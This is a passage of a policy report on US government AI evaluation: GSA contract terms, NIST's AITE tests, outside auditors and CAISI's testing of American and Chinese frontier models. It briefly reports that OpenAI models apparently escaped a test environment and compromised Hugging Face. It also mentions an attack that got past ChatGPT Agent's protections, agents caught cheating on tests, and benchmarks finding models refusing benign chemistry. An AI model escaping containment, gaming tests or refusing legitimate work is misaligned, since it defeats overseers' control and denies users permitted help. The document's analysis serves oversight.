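The criteria are still vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, she worried that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor. GSA cut most references to the "unbiased AI principles" that Trump had ordered agencies to apply when buying models, and it removed the list of principles from the clause. But vendors must still provide documents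 and testing methods related to those principles on request.

McSherry's objection is a good one on measurement grounds alone. The first practice in NIST's draft guide to benchmarks is to write down what a test should measure before running it. Without a definition of "ideological content," evaluators can't do that, and two agencies could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The Center could help GSA write a definition, but neither has said whether their joint evaluations will cover ideology.

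NIST otherwise has a small part in the clause. The March draft mentions NIST once, in a request for documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In the final version, GSA uses an appendix of that framework to define which subcontractors must follow some of the terms, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes.

### One agency's decision, from choice to monitoring

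The table uses the earlier hypothetical example of a benefits agency that wants a model to answer the public's questions about eligibility. For each stage, it lists the relevant public NIST material and what the agency would still need unless GSA or the Center has supplied it privately.

| Stage | NIST material | What the agency still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing candidates | Draft benchmark guide, on setting objectives and selecting tests | Scores on tasks like its own |
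| Testing before purchase | The same draft, on running and reporting tests, and the report on statistical models | A checklist for buyers, a set of benefits questions and a pass mark |
| Trying the model with staff | Draft guide on uplift, open for comment until February 2027 | Final guidance, and results from trials at other agencies |
| Writing the contract | AI Risk Management Framework, for documentation and subcontractors | A definition of what the government will test for |
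| Monitoring the model in use | The draft benchmark guide's practice on tracking results | The promised tools, and advice on when to test again |

The agency could start on USAi, where a few caseworkers might try several models on old letters with the personal details removed. This would rule out the worst candidates with little effort. The agency's choice also depends on which companies the government allows it to use. GSA made products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI available to all agencies in August 2025, but by March 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had led to a government-wide ban on the company.

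NIST's material is strongest for the next stage, the formal test, but the agency would still have to write the questions and set a pass mark itself.

The agency would have the least help with monitoring. Under GSA's clause, a vendor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse. But an update that improves the model on average could still introduce errors about disability benefits, the one subject the agency cares about, and the vendor may not know there is anything to report.

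The agency therefore needs its own checks, and small ones don't detect much. Suppose staff review 100 replies a month and normally find 8 errors, but one month they find 12. Even if the model hadn't changed, they would find 12 or more in about one month in ten, so the rise is weak evidence of a change. With 1,000 replies, a rise from 80 errors to 120 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Useful monitoring tools would have to help an agency decide how many replies to check and when a change is large enough to act on. They would also have to allow for changes in what people ask, since a new benefit rule can lead to harder questions even if the model stays the same.

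When a vendor replaces a model, the agency has to start testing again. GSA's March draft would have required vendors to make reasonable efforts to offer a successor alongside the old model for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. Thirty days is plenty of time to rerun a benchmark but short for a trial with caseworkers. An agency should check whether its contract includes a similar overlap period.

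### How the AI Technology Evaluation works

AITE could eventually help with one of the agency's problems, its lack of a good private question set. NIST launched the program on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. AITE belongs to the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not the Center, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes it as the latest evaluation that the Information Technology Laboratory manages.

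Participation is voluntary, and participants can provide either data or a model. A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. In return, the provider learns how leading models do on that task without having to build a test. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on every test in the program. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and the rules may apply.

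NIST then runs each model on the data. Developers don't see the questions or answers in advance. NIST uses the same data and scoring rule for every model on a test, and takes models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. It treats submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive material that agencies must protect, according to NIST's *FAQs*.

The last step is publication. In its road map for the program, NIST (2026) commits to a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its score with a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* adds that the agency will identify the organizations that submitted the models and update its summary reports at least once a year. A developer that enters therefore can't keep a bad result private, which probably discourages some from entering.

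NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases and eventually wants hundreds of tests. In the first phase, it will accept only a "very limited number" of outside models and tests while it works out its procedures. It has set no dates for the later phases. The benefits agency could offer its questions now, but NIST will at first select data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. The first three tests all involve images.

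### The first three tests

All three tests are for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. NIST published results for each test, but as of mid-August 2026 they covered only one model, an open-source model released in fall 2025. *AITE Test Results* calls it "Example Model 1", and NIST doesn't identify the model or its developer. No outside participant had appeared by mid-August, about two weeks into the evaluation period, and it is unclear whether any joined later in the year.

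Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column gives the score for answering without looking at the images, calculated from NIST's formulas.

| Test | Trials | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 at most |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1, or 0.01 on the raw scale |

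Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap individual electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. Experts tune them largely by trial and error, adjusting voltages and studying diagrams of the electrical response. In the test specified by NIST (2026), a model looks at part of such a diagram and gives the probability that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better. If the right answer is a single dot, the correct probabilities are 0, 1 and 0. A model that always answers one-third for each state is off by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which gives a score of 2/9, or about 0.22. The example model had a higher error than this uniform guess.

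The genomics test asks a model to look at images of a genome region and decide whether all the variants in a list are correct. Variants are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. Software that identifies them makes mistakes, especially in difficult regions, so NIST chose images of those regions. NIST (2026) scores the model by averaging the rate at which it accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones, so lower scores are better. A model that accepts every list scores (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. The example model did worse, scoring 0.56, and reversing all its answers would have given a score of 0.44.

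The public safety test has three frames from a video in each trial, and the model answers yes or no to whether they provide evidence of a public safety event. The videos are scripted and mostly shot from a distance. NIST (2026) sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a miss and assumes that an event occurs in 1% of cases. The normalized score is then

miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

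where 1,980 is 20 × 0.99/0.01. A model that always answers no misses every event and scores 1. A model that catches every event but raises just two false alarms in the whole test scores at least 1.32, which is worse. These weights are odd for emergency response, where missing a fire usually costs far more than making a dispatcher look at some pictures. NIST may have reversed them by mistake.

The example model's result is also ambiguous, because NIST doesn't state on its results page whether 0.069 is its normalized score or its raw cost. If it is the normalized score, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events, which is excellent. If it is the raw cost, the model did almost seven times worse than always answering no, which scores 0.01.

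These numbers mainly show that NIST's system can run a model and produce a score. They are weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do with such images, and NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks.

### What blind data costs in outside scrutiny

Blind data works against contamination because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never had, or tune its prompts on them.

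The protection depends partly on where the model runs. The images can stay at NIST if a developer hands over its model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, NIST has to send the images there and trust the developer not to keep them. This could matter a good deal for frontier models, because companies usually guard their most capable models closely. Scores also reveal a little about the images. A developer that entered 50 slightly different versions of a model could keep the one with the best score, and some of its lead would be luck with those particular images.

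Because the test data is secret, outsiders can't check it. They can question the weights in the public safety test because NIST published the formula, but they can't look through the 9,000 frames for wrong labels or judge whether the scripted scenes resemble what a city's cameras record. Outsiders can do this kind of checking on public benchmarks. The Princeton researchers, for example, set aside the τ-bench tasks with known grading errors.

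NIST has done some of the checking itself. Four experts separately inspected every labeled diagram in the quantum dot test. An expert only spot-checked the genome data, for which NIST relied on earlier validation of its method. NIST could further reassure outsiders by releasing a few sample questions from each test, publishing old datasets once it replaces them, or letting vetted researchers inspect the current ones.

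GSA's contract tests raise the same problem with higher stakes. Secret benchmarks make sense there too, since a vendor that knew the questions could prepare for them. But a vendor that can't see the questions can't find out whether the answer key was wrong, and a poor score could lose it a contract, not just some prestige as a poor AITE score does.

### Why the first tests say little about severe risks

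Kelley described AITE as focused on AI safety and part of the administration's work with major developers on model safety. NIST describes it in terms of performance, which fits the first tests better. A model that checks lists of genome variants well might be useful in a medical laboratory, but its score is poor evidence of whether it could help someone make a pathogen. None of the three tests involves planning an attack, writing harmful code or using tools.

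The procedure is also unsuited to that purpose. Each model gets a fixed prompt or a set form of question and returns a short answer, which involves far less elicitation than a search for dangerous abilities needs. NIST also publishes every score by name, which suits a test of image recognition but not one of bioweapons knowledge. The Center's tests for national-security risks are separate from AITE.

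PYMNTS connected the launch to reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AITE offers little protection against such an incident. NIST says its testbed is "sequestered" to keep test data away from developers and out of training sets, which is a different engineering problem from containing an AI agent that is trying to break out. The containment problem doesn't arise with a model that can only label pictures.

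## Which outside evaluators took part, and how

The White House wanted NIST to build its evaluations ecosystem with researchers, companies and other agencies. Between July 2025 and early December 2026, outside organizations took part in five ways. Sending a comment might take a few days' work, while building a test with the Center took more than a year.

| Form of participation | Who took part | Known result |
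|---|---|---|
| Commenting on drafts | Princeton researchers, civil rights groups, The Box Commons and others | NIST appears not to have published a final benchmark guide |
| Joining the AI Consortium | More than 280 organizations since 2023 | A new name and six task groups, but no published technique or metric |
| Attending meetings | Foreign testing bodies, companies, practitioners and webinar audiences | One report based partly on workshops |
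| Joint research under a CRADA | OpenMined, a software nonprofit | No published results |
| Building a test for the government | Scale AI | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark |

### Comments on drafts

Anyone can comment on a NIST draft, but it is hard to trace what a comment changes. Neither the feedback on the benchmark guide nor a final version has been published, so outsiders cannot see which suggestions the Center accepted.

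Academic groups were commenting before the Action Plan. In late 2024 the Center asked how to assess AI models designed for chemistry and biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) asked for guidance on which of these models are likely to have dangerous capabilities. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that existing chemistry and biology benchmarks were intended for chatbots, not for these specialized models. It also warned that evaluators can easily overinterpret a model's ability to produce one particular output.

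### What the AI Consortium did

The Action Plan told the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium, whose members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, as well as nonprofits and state and local governments. The consortium showed little sign of activity for at least ten months. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the 29 May 2026 announcement as the first news of the consortium in some time. NIST had never shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

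NIST's wording also suggests a long pause. In late July 2026, its *AI Consortium FAQs* said activities would "resume in earnest" in August, more than a year after the White House published its plan.

Most of the known work in that period was administrative. NIST renamed the consortium, added innovation and adoption to its goals, invited new members, and required existing members to sign an amended agreement. Foreign organizations can apply, but individuals can't. NIST accepts qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis.

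Three of the six task groups are working on the draft standards, documentation templates and risk toolkit described earlier. A fourth is to identify gaps and open questions in evaluation science. The BENGAL group is to work with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, on language model problems such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information, so that intelligence analysts can use the models with more confidence. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, whose members will share insights on measurement and evaluation. This is the only group whose stated subject is one of the severe risks in the Action Plan. None of the six focuses mainly on AI-enabled cyberattacks or loss of human control.

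It is unclear whether any of the groups has met since August. NIST promises the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes only to members. Members can't easily tell anyone else, because the amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to a set paragraph. They may also repost NIST's announcements, and they must send NIST a draft of any opinion article for clearance.

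NIST has a good reason for some restriction, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as a government endorsement of its product. The set paragraph includes a sentence ruling that out. But the rule also covers criticism, so a member who publicly said a task group was wasting its time would break the agreement.

Because the record is missing, outsiders can't confirm that consortium members jointly created new ways to measure AI, the most important part of the White House's instruction. The consortium may still have been active.

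### Whether the twice-yearly meetings took place

NIST doesn't appear to have publicly identified any event as one of the twice-yearly meetings the Center was supposed to hold for federal agencies and researchers.

The nearest match is a December 2025 meeting at which the Center hosted the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with representatives of industry and other technical organizations. NIST linked the Center's work in the network to the Action Plan. But the network is made up of government bodies from different countries, and its meeting isn't obviously a forum for American agencies such as a benefits office or a transport regulator.

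Staff also held workshops with practitioners, and NIST combined the findings with a literature review in its report NIST AI 800-4. This is the clearest case of a meeting that led to a publication. The public webinars reached many more people, but the Information Technology Laboratory ran them. Federal experts can also work together through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. Edwards describes the group as taking part in the Center's model tests. Any meetings it holds are probably closed to most researchers.

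There is no public evidence that the Center held any meeting that strictly fits the White House's description, though a generous count that combines these events could reach two a year.

### OpenMined and evaluation with confidential data

On 27 March 2026 the Center announced a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for working with data that its owners can't share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, for reasons that might include trade secrets, privacy law or national security.

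OpenMined's main tool is PySyft, which lets researchers analyze non-public data without seeing it or getting a copy, as ExecutiveGov explains. Suppose a university wants to find out whether an AI assistant helps caseworkers at the hypothetical benefits agency decide claims faster. The agency can't hand over claimants' files. A typical arrangement would work like this:

1. The agency keeps the files on its own server and gives the researchers a description of them, perhaps with some invented records in the same format.
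2. The researchers write their analysis code, try it on the invented records and submit it.
3. The agency checks that the code won't reveal anything about individual claimants, and then runs it on the real files.
4. The researchers receive only the approved result, such as the average time per claim with and without the assistant.

The third step is harder than it looks because averages that seem harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. If the average payment to 100 claimants is $812, and the average without one particular woman is $810, her payment is 100 × 812 − 99 × 810, or $1,010. The agency therefore has to consider all the researchers' requests together. It can also refuse questions about small or overlapping groups, or add a little random noise to each answer.

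When an outside evaluator tests a frontier model, the developer may not want to hand over the model, and the evaluator may not want to hand over the questions. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware that even the computer's owner can't look into. Both sides load their material, the enclave runs the test, and only the score comes out. NIST hasn't specified whether the AI Technology Evaluation will use secure enclaves, but they would suit it when a model has to run on its developer's own servers.

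Evaluators often find faulty answer keys and cheating agents by reading the raw transcripts, which they can't do if secrecy limits them to a score. A useful system would have to let at least one trusted person see more than the score.

NIST says the research will inform voluntary standards and best practices, including for measuring productivity gains. The partners appear to have published no results by early December. Eight months isn't long for a research project, so this is only weak evidence of trouble.

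### Scale AI and DualChem

Scale's work went further because it produced a finished test, DualChem. The company and the Center announced their CRADA in February 2025, five months before the Action Plan, and Scale released the test on 28 October 2026. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy head, told FedScoop that the company brought skill and capacity for building tests, while the government contributed its knowledge of risks and its ability to bring people together. When Scale asked which national-security subject to begin with, the government chose chemistry.

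DualChem consists of 600 ambiguous questions that a student, an industrial chemist or a poisoner might ask, whereas older benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests.

The refusal results may be more useful to a developer than the accuracy results, because whether the models answered a question didn't depend on how its risk compared with its benefit.

A refusal rate alone would not reveal this problem. If 50 of 100 questions are dangerous, a model that refuses exactly those 50 has the same refusal rate as a model that refuses 50 at random, but the second model answers about 25 dangerous questions and refuses about 25 harmless ones.

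Other benchmarks from the same months had similar findings, so Scale's result is probably not just an accident of its own questions. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including benign chemistry, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing. In cybersecurity, *CyberDualEval* (2026) used 430 tasks, each in three phases: analyzing a software flaw, demonstrating it, and writing an attack that exploits it. The researchers scored each response by how much work it would save someone planning unauthorized misuse. They concluded that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

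The security implications of the accuracy figures are less clear. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead, said her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model, but a question-and-answer test involves no novices. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a test for dangerous capabilities should establish what risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. That means specifying the attacker, the obstacle the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale or required expertise. The best model's accuracy of about 67% doesn't supply any of these. *onepot-Bench 0* gives another reason for caution, since frontier models did reasonably well on basic questions about small molecules but struggled with decisions that depend on real laboratory results.

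Scale has a commercial interest in the test's success because it sells testing and evaluation infrastructure to governments and companies. Fenkell called the collaboration a possible "blueprint" and said Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. None of this makes the scores wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them because Scale keeps the data private to prevent contamination. The Center could help by publishing its own assessment of the questions and scoring.

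It is also unclear whether any agency has used DualChem in a decision. Fenkell said analyzing the results and making policy from them is the government's job, and declined to give details of Scale's other work with the Center.

### Evaluators whom developers choose

Much outside testing of frontier models doesn't involve NIST. A developer picks an evaluator, agrees with it on what to test, and gives it access to a model for a limited time. An article in Fortune (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the organizations with the necessary expertise, along with cybersecurity and audit firms. It argues that what's missing is a system that "requires and rewards independent evaluation", not talent. Independent results could help insurers, who have no trusted outside basis for pricing catastrophic AI risks.

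The arrangement gives developers a lot of influence over outside evaluators. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI "can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations". Tech Policy Press adds that many assessors are small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs access to the model, and the developer can offer its next model to a different evaluator.

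This can bias the results even if everyone is honest. Suppose one evaluator finds serious problems in eight of every ten models and another, with a less thorough method, finds them in two. Developers who want a smooth release will tend to hire the second, which will then grow faster.

Embedded evaluators might reduce some of these problems. They work inside a developer for an extended period, with access closer to an employee's, so they can examine a model during training and see tests that the company doesn't publish. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. But an evaluator who spends a year in a company's office may come to share its assumptions, and the company still decides which evaluators to admit.

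### The auditors promised in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
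- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to discuss deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 the signatories are to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

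The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an auditor needs standards to audit against. An auditor could use the month to prepare, or even help write the standards, although it would then be checking its own work.

Each company chooses its own auditor. According to Kumari in *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Standards that NIST developed in an open process might reduce that risk, but none of the four layers gives NIST a role.

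Auditing a company's controls also differs from evaluating its models. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran its cyberattack test before every release and recorded the results properly. The test could still be too easy, or the elicitation too weak, to show what the model can do. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire someone to examine both its controls and its models, or meet its commitment with an audit of its controls alone.

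The accord is voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what role government testing has left if the largest developers set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. The answer isn't clear from NIST's work so far. One possible role is to make sure the outsiders are competent and independent.

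### The case for accreditation and independent funding

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse for independent AI evaluations. They compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft, drugs and company accounts, where the public doesn't have to rely on a firm's assessment of itself. They argue that AI safety claims depend entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors the developers select. This is slightly overstated, because NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested models, though it rarely publishes results for American ones.

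The clearinghouse would accredit auditors that meet minimum standards. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund the system, but the clearinghouse would assign an accredited auditor to each audit, so a developer couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. Assigning auditors is the best part of the proposal, because accreditation alone would leave developers free to pick the most lenient accredited auditor.

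According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 policy framework that "self-assessment is not enough" and calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for evaluators. Fathom campaigns for this kind of system, so it has a reason to emphasize industry support. In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already recorded warnings that companies can capture the auditors they hire. It favored more federal support for independent auditing, including research money, data and computing power.

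In an opt-in system, the developers with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to stay out. Insurers or government buyers could pressure them by asking for an accredited audit, or Congress could require one. At the state level, California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits, as Crowell & Moring note. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, also includes independent evaluation.

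Accreditation also requires a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones. In other fields, NIST's reference materials help with this. An AI version might be a model with a known hidden ability that every applicant would have to find. NIST has published no such test, and its draft benchmark guide covers only part of what an auditor of frontier models would need to do.

### The case against a government gatekeeper

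The administration prefers to avoid new requirements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump, whose argument is about China, has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and rejects calls for a slowdown. If every release had to wait for a federal test, a shortage of testers could delay even harmless models, and foreign developers would not have to wait.

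Other reasons for caution don't depend on a race. Evaluation methods are immature, and a single official test could lock in a mistake that competing evaluators would have caught. Developers might share less with an agency that could block their products than they now share with the Center. And a government that can stop a release can use that power for political ends, which is a practical concern given the vague "ideological content" tests in GSA's contracts.

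Garcia and Siegel Singh accept part of the last point. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they expect more partisan influence on them. This is one reason they prefer private auditors under federal oversight to an agency that does all the testing. But a clearinghouse with direct government oversight could face the same pressure. An administration might push it to drop an auditor whose findings embarrassed a favored company, or to assign a hostile auditor to a company the administration disliked.

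Most of these objections apply more strongly to a government veto over releases than to accreditation. A clearinghouse could assign auditors and publish their conclusions without the power to block a model's release. Rules fixed in advance, such as random assignment among qualified auditors, would also leave officials less room to interfere. The objection about immature methods is harder to answer, because an accreditor has to decide which methods count as competent. The accreditor could reduce the harm by testing whether evaluators find known problems and letting them choose their own methods.

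NTIA wanted private auditors to evaluate AI, but it also recommended that the federal government build its own capacity to do so, as a backstop to make sure the auditors do their job. Without that capacity, the government would have to rely on auditors' claims about a model's safety, much as it now has to rely on developers' claims.

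## How the Center tests frontier models

The Center is the main federal body that tests AI models before their release. But it has published far more about its tests of Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without an agreement with the developer, than about its work on American models.

### The agreements with developers

The Center announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the Center has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the White House later told it to take the announcement down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

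According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow the Center to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and do other research with the developers. They also support testing in classified environments, which matters because some of the government's knowledge about weapons is secret. An evaluator can't enter a classified question about a warhead into a company's ordinary servers or let the company's staff see the expected answer.

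The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the agreements as voluntary and focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's announcement doesn't mention a duty to submit every model, a duty to delay release until the Center has finished testing, or a minimum testing period. A company could perhaps give the Center three days to test a model and then release it.

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a separate voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The law firm expects the Center to have a meaningful role in reviewing those models.

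### One evaluation, from access to findings

A test begins when the developer gives the Center access to a model. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its published comparisons, the Center sent its questions to the models through cloud services, so it didn't need copies of them. It ran Chinese open-weight models on its own cloud servers, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. (NIST published this report, like the others below, under the Center's name at the time.)

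The developer then has to decide which safeguards to switch off. System-level safeguards are software around the model, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. For the GLM-5.2 report, the Center measured the capabilities of three American models with their system-level safeguards off but their trained refusals still in place. The scores may therefore underestimate what someone could do with a stolen copy after training the refusals out of it.

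To elicit the models' abilities in its published tests of AI agents, the Center mostly used a standard scaffold from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. It also usually gave each model a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Output tokens count in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including repeats, counts at a further 2%. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million new ones, but rereads its own transcript until its total input reaches 20 million, has used 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 830,000 weighted tokens.

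That would just fit within the 1 million that the Center allowed for each task on PortBench, a programming test, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. On ExploitBench, another hacking test, the Center limited each model to 300 messages per task. A fixed budget makes the comparison between models fairer, but the test may not show the most a model can do, because an attacker with more money could let the agent run for longer.

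Small choices in test setup also affect scores. When the Center tested GLM-5.2 on math, it used a prompt published by the model's developer, Z.ai, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. The Center also reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Experts from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that the Center convenes. Their knowledge probably matters most for interpreting a model's answers. A software tester can tell that a recipe looks plausible, but it may take a weapons specialist to see that one of the steps would fail.

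Finally, the Center reports its findings to the developer, which decides whether to act. The clearest public example concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The Center found two new security vulnerabilities and built a demonstration attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. The finding was valuable because an attacker who could make five independent attempts at those odds would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarizes OpenAI's account. The public knows about the vulnerabilities because OpenAI chose to disclose them, and a developer has less reason to publicize a flaw it couldn't fix.

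### What outsiders can verify of the 40 evaluations

By 5 May 2026 the Center had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. If the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month.

NIST's announcement doesn't name the models or define an evaluation, so it's hard to tell how much work the Center did. Forty evaluations could mean that it tested 40 models for every severe risk, or that it tested ten models four times each, for one risk at a time. The phrase "such evaluations" seems to refer to work under the agreements, so the total probably excludes the Center's tests of Chinese models.

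Outsiders can confirm some of the access indirectly from the GLM-5.2 report. It includes scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with their system-level safeguards disabled. Anthropic had decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The public can't use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 with those safeguards off, so the Center clearly had special access to all three models. The report doesn't state whether the Center tested them before release, what it told the companies, or whether the companies changed anything as a result.

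### Capability scores for Chinese models

The Center's reports on Chinese models are the best evidence of how it tests models. In June 2026, administration officials told the Center to stop publishing model assessments, but two more came out in July.

The earliest of these reports, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The size of the lead depended heavily on the task. In scores that CAISI published that December, V3.1 scored 40% on the hacking exercises in Cybench, and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model, Anthropic's Opus 4, scored 90.2%.

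The December report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Center called it "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and math. The table only partly supports this. The two models tied on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, where agents try to exploit known security flaws, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

By 2026 the Center had added harder tests. The table shows percentage scores from the GLM-5.2 report. Most have standard errors between 1 and 5 points.

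| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
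| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models almost match the American ones on GPQA-Diamond, but are far behind on PortBench, which the Center built and keeps private. Contamination of the public tests could explain only part of this gap, since the Chinese models are also behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. They may be weaker at long tasks with tools.

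The Center combines such results on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 39% of the time.

The Center concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. The Center's later report rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. The drop from eight months to six doesn't show that China was catching up, because the Center changed its set of benchmarks between the reports. For instance, the GLM-5.2 report has no scores for abstract reasoning, where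 V4 Pro had done poorly.

### The dispute over the gap

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticized the V4 Pro report for depicting a widening gap between American and Chinese models. The article cited an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stays roughly constant, and suggested that the Center "likely has its own political agenda".

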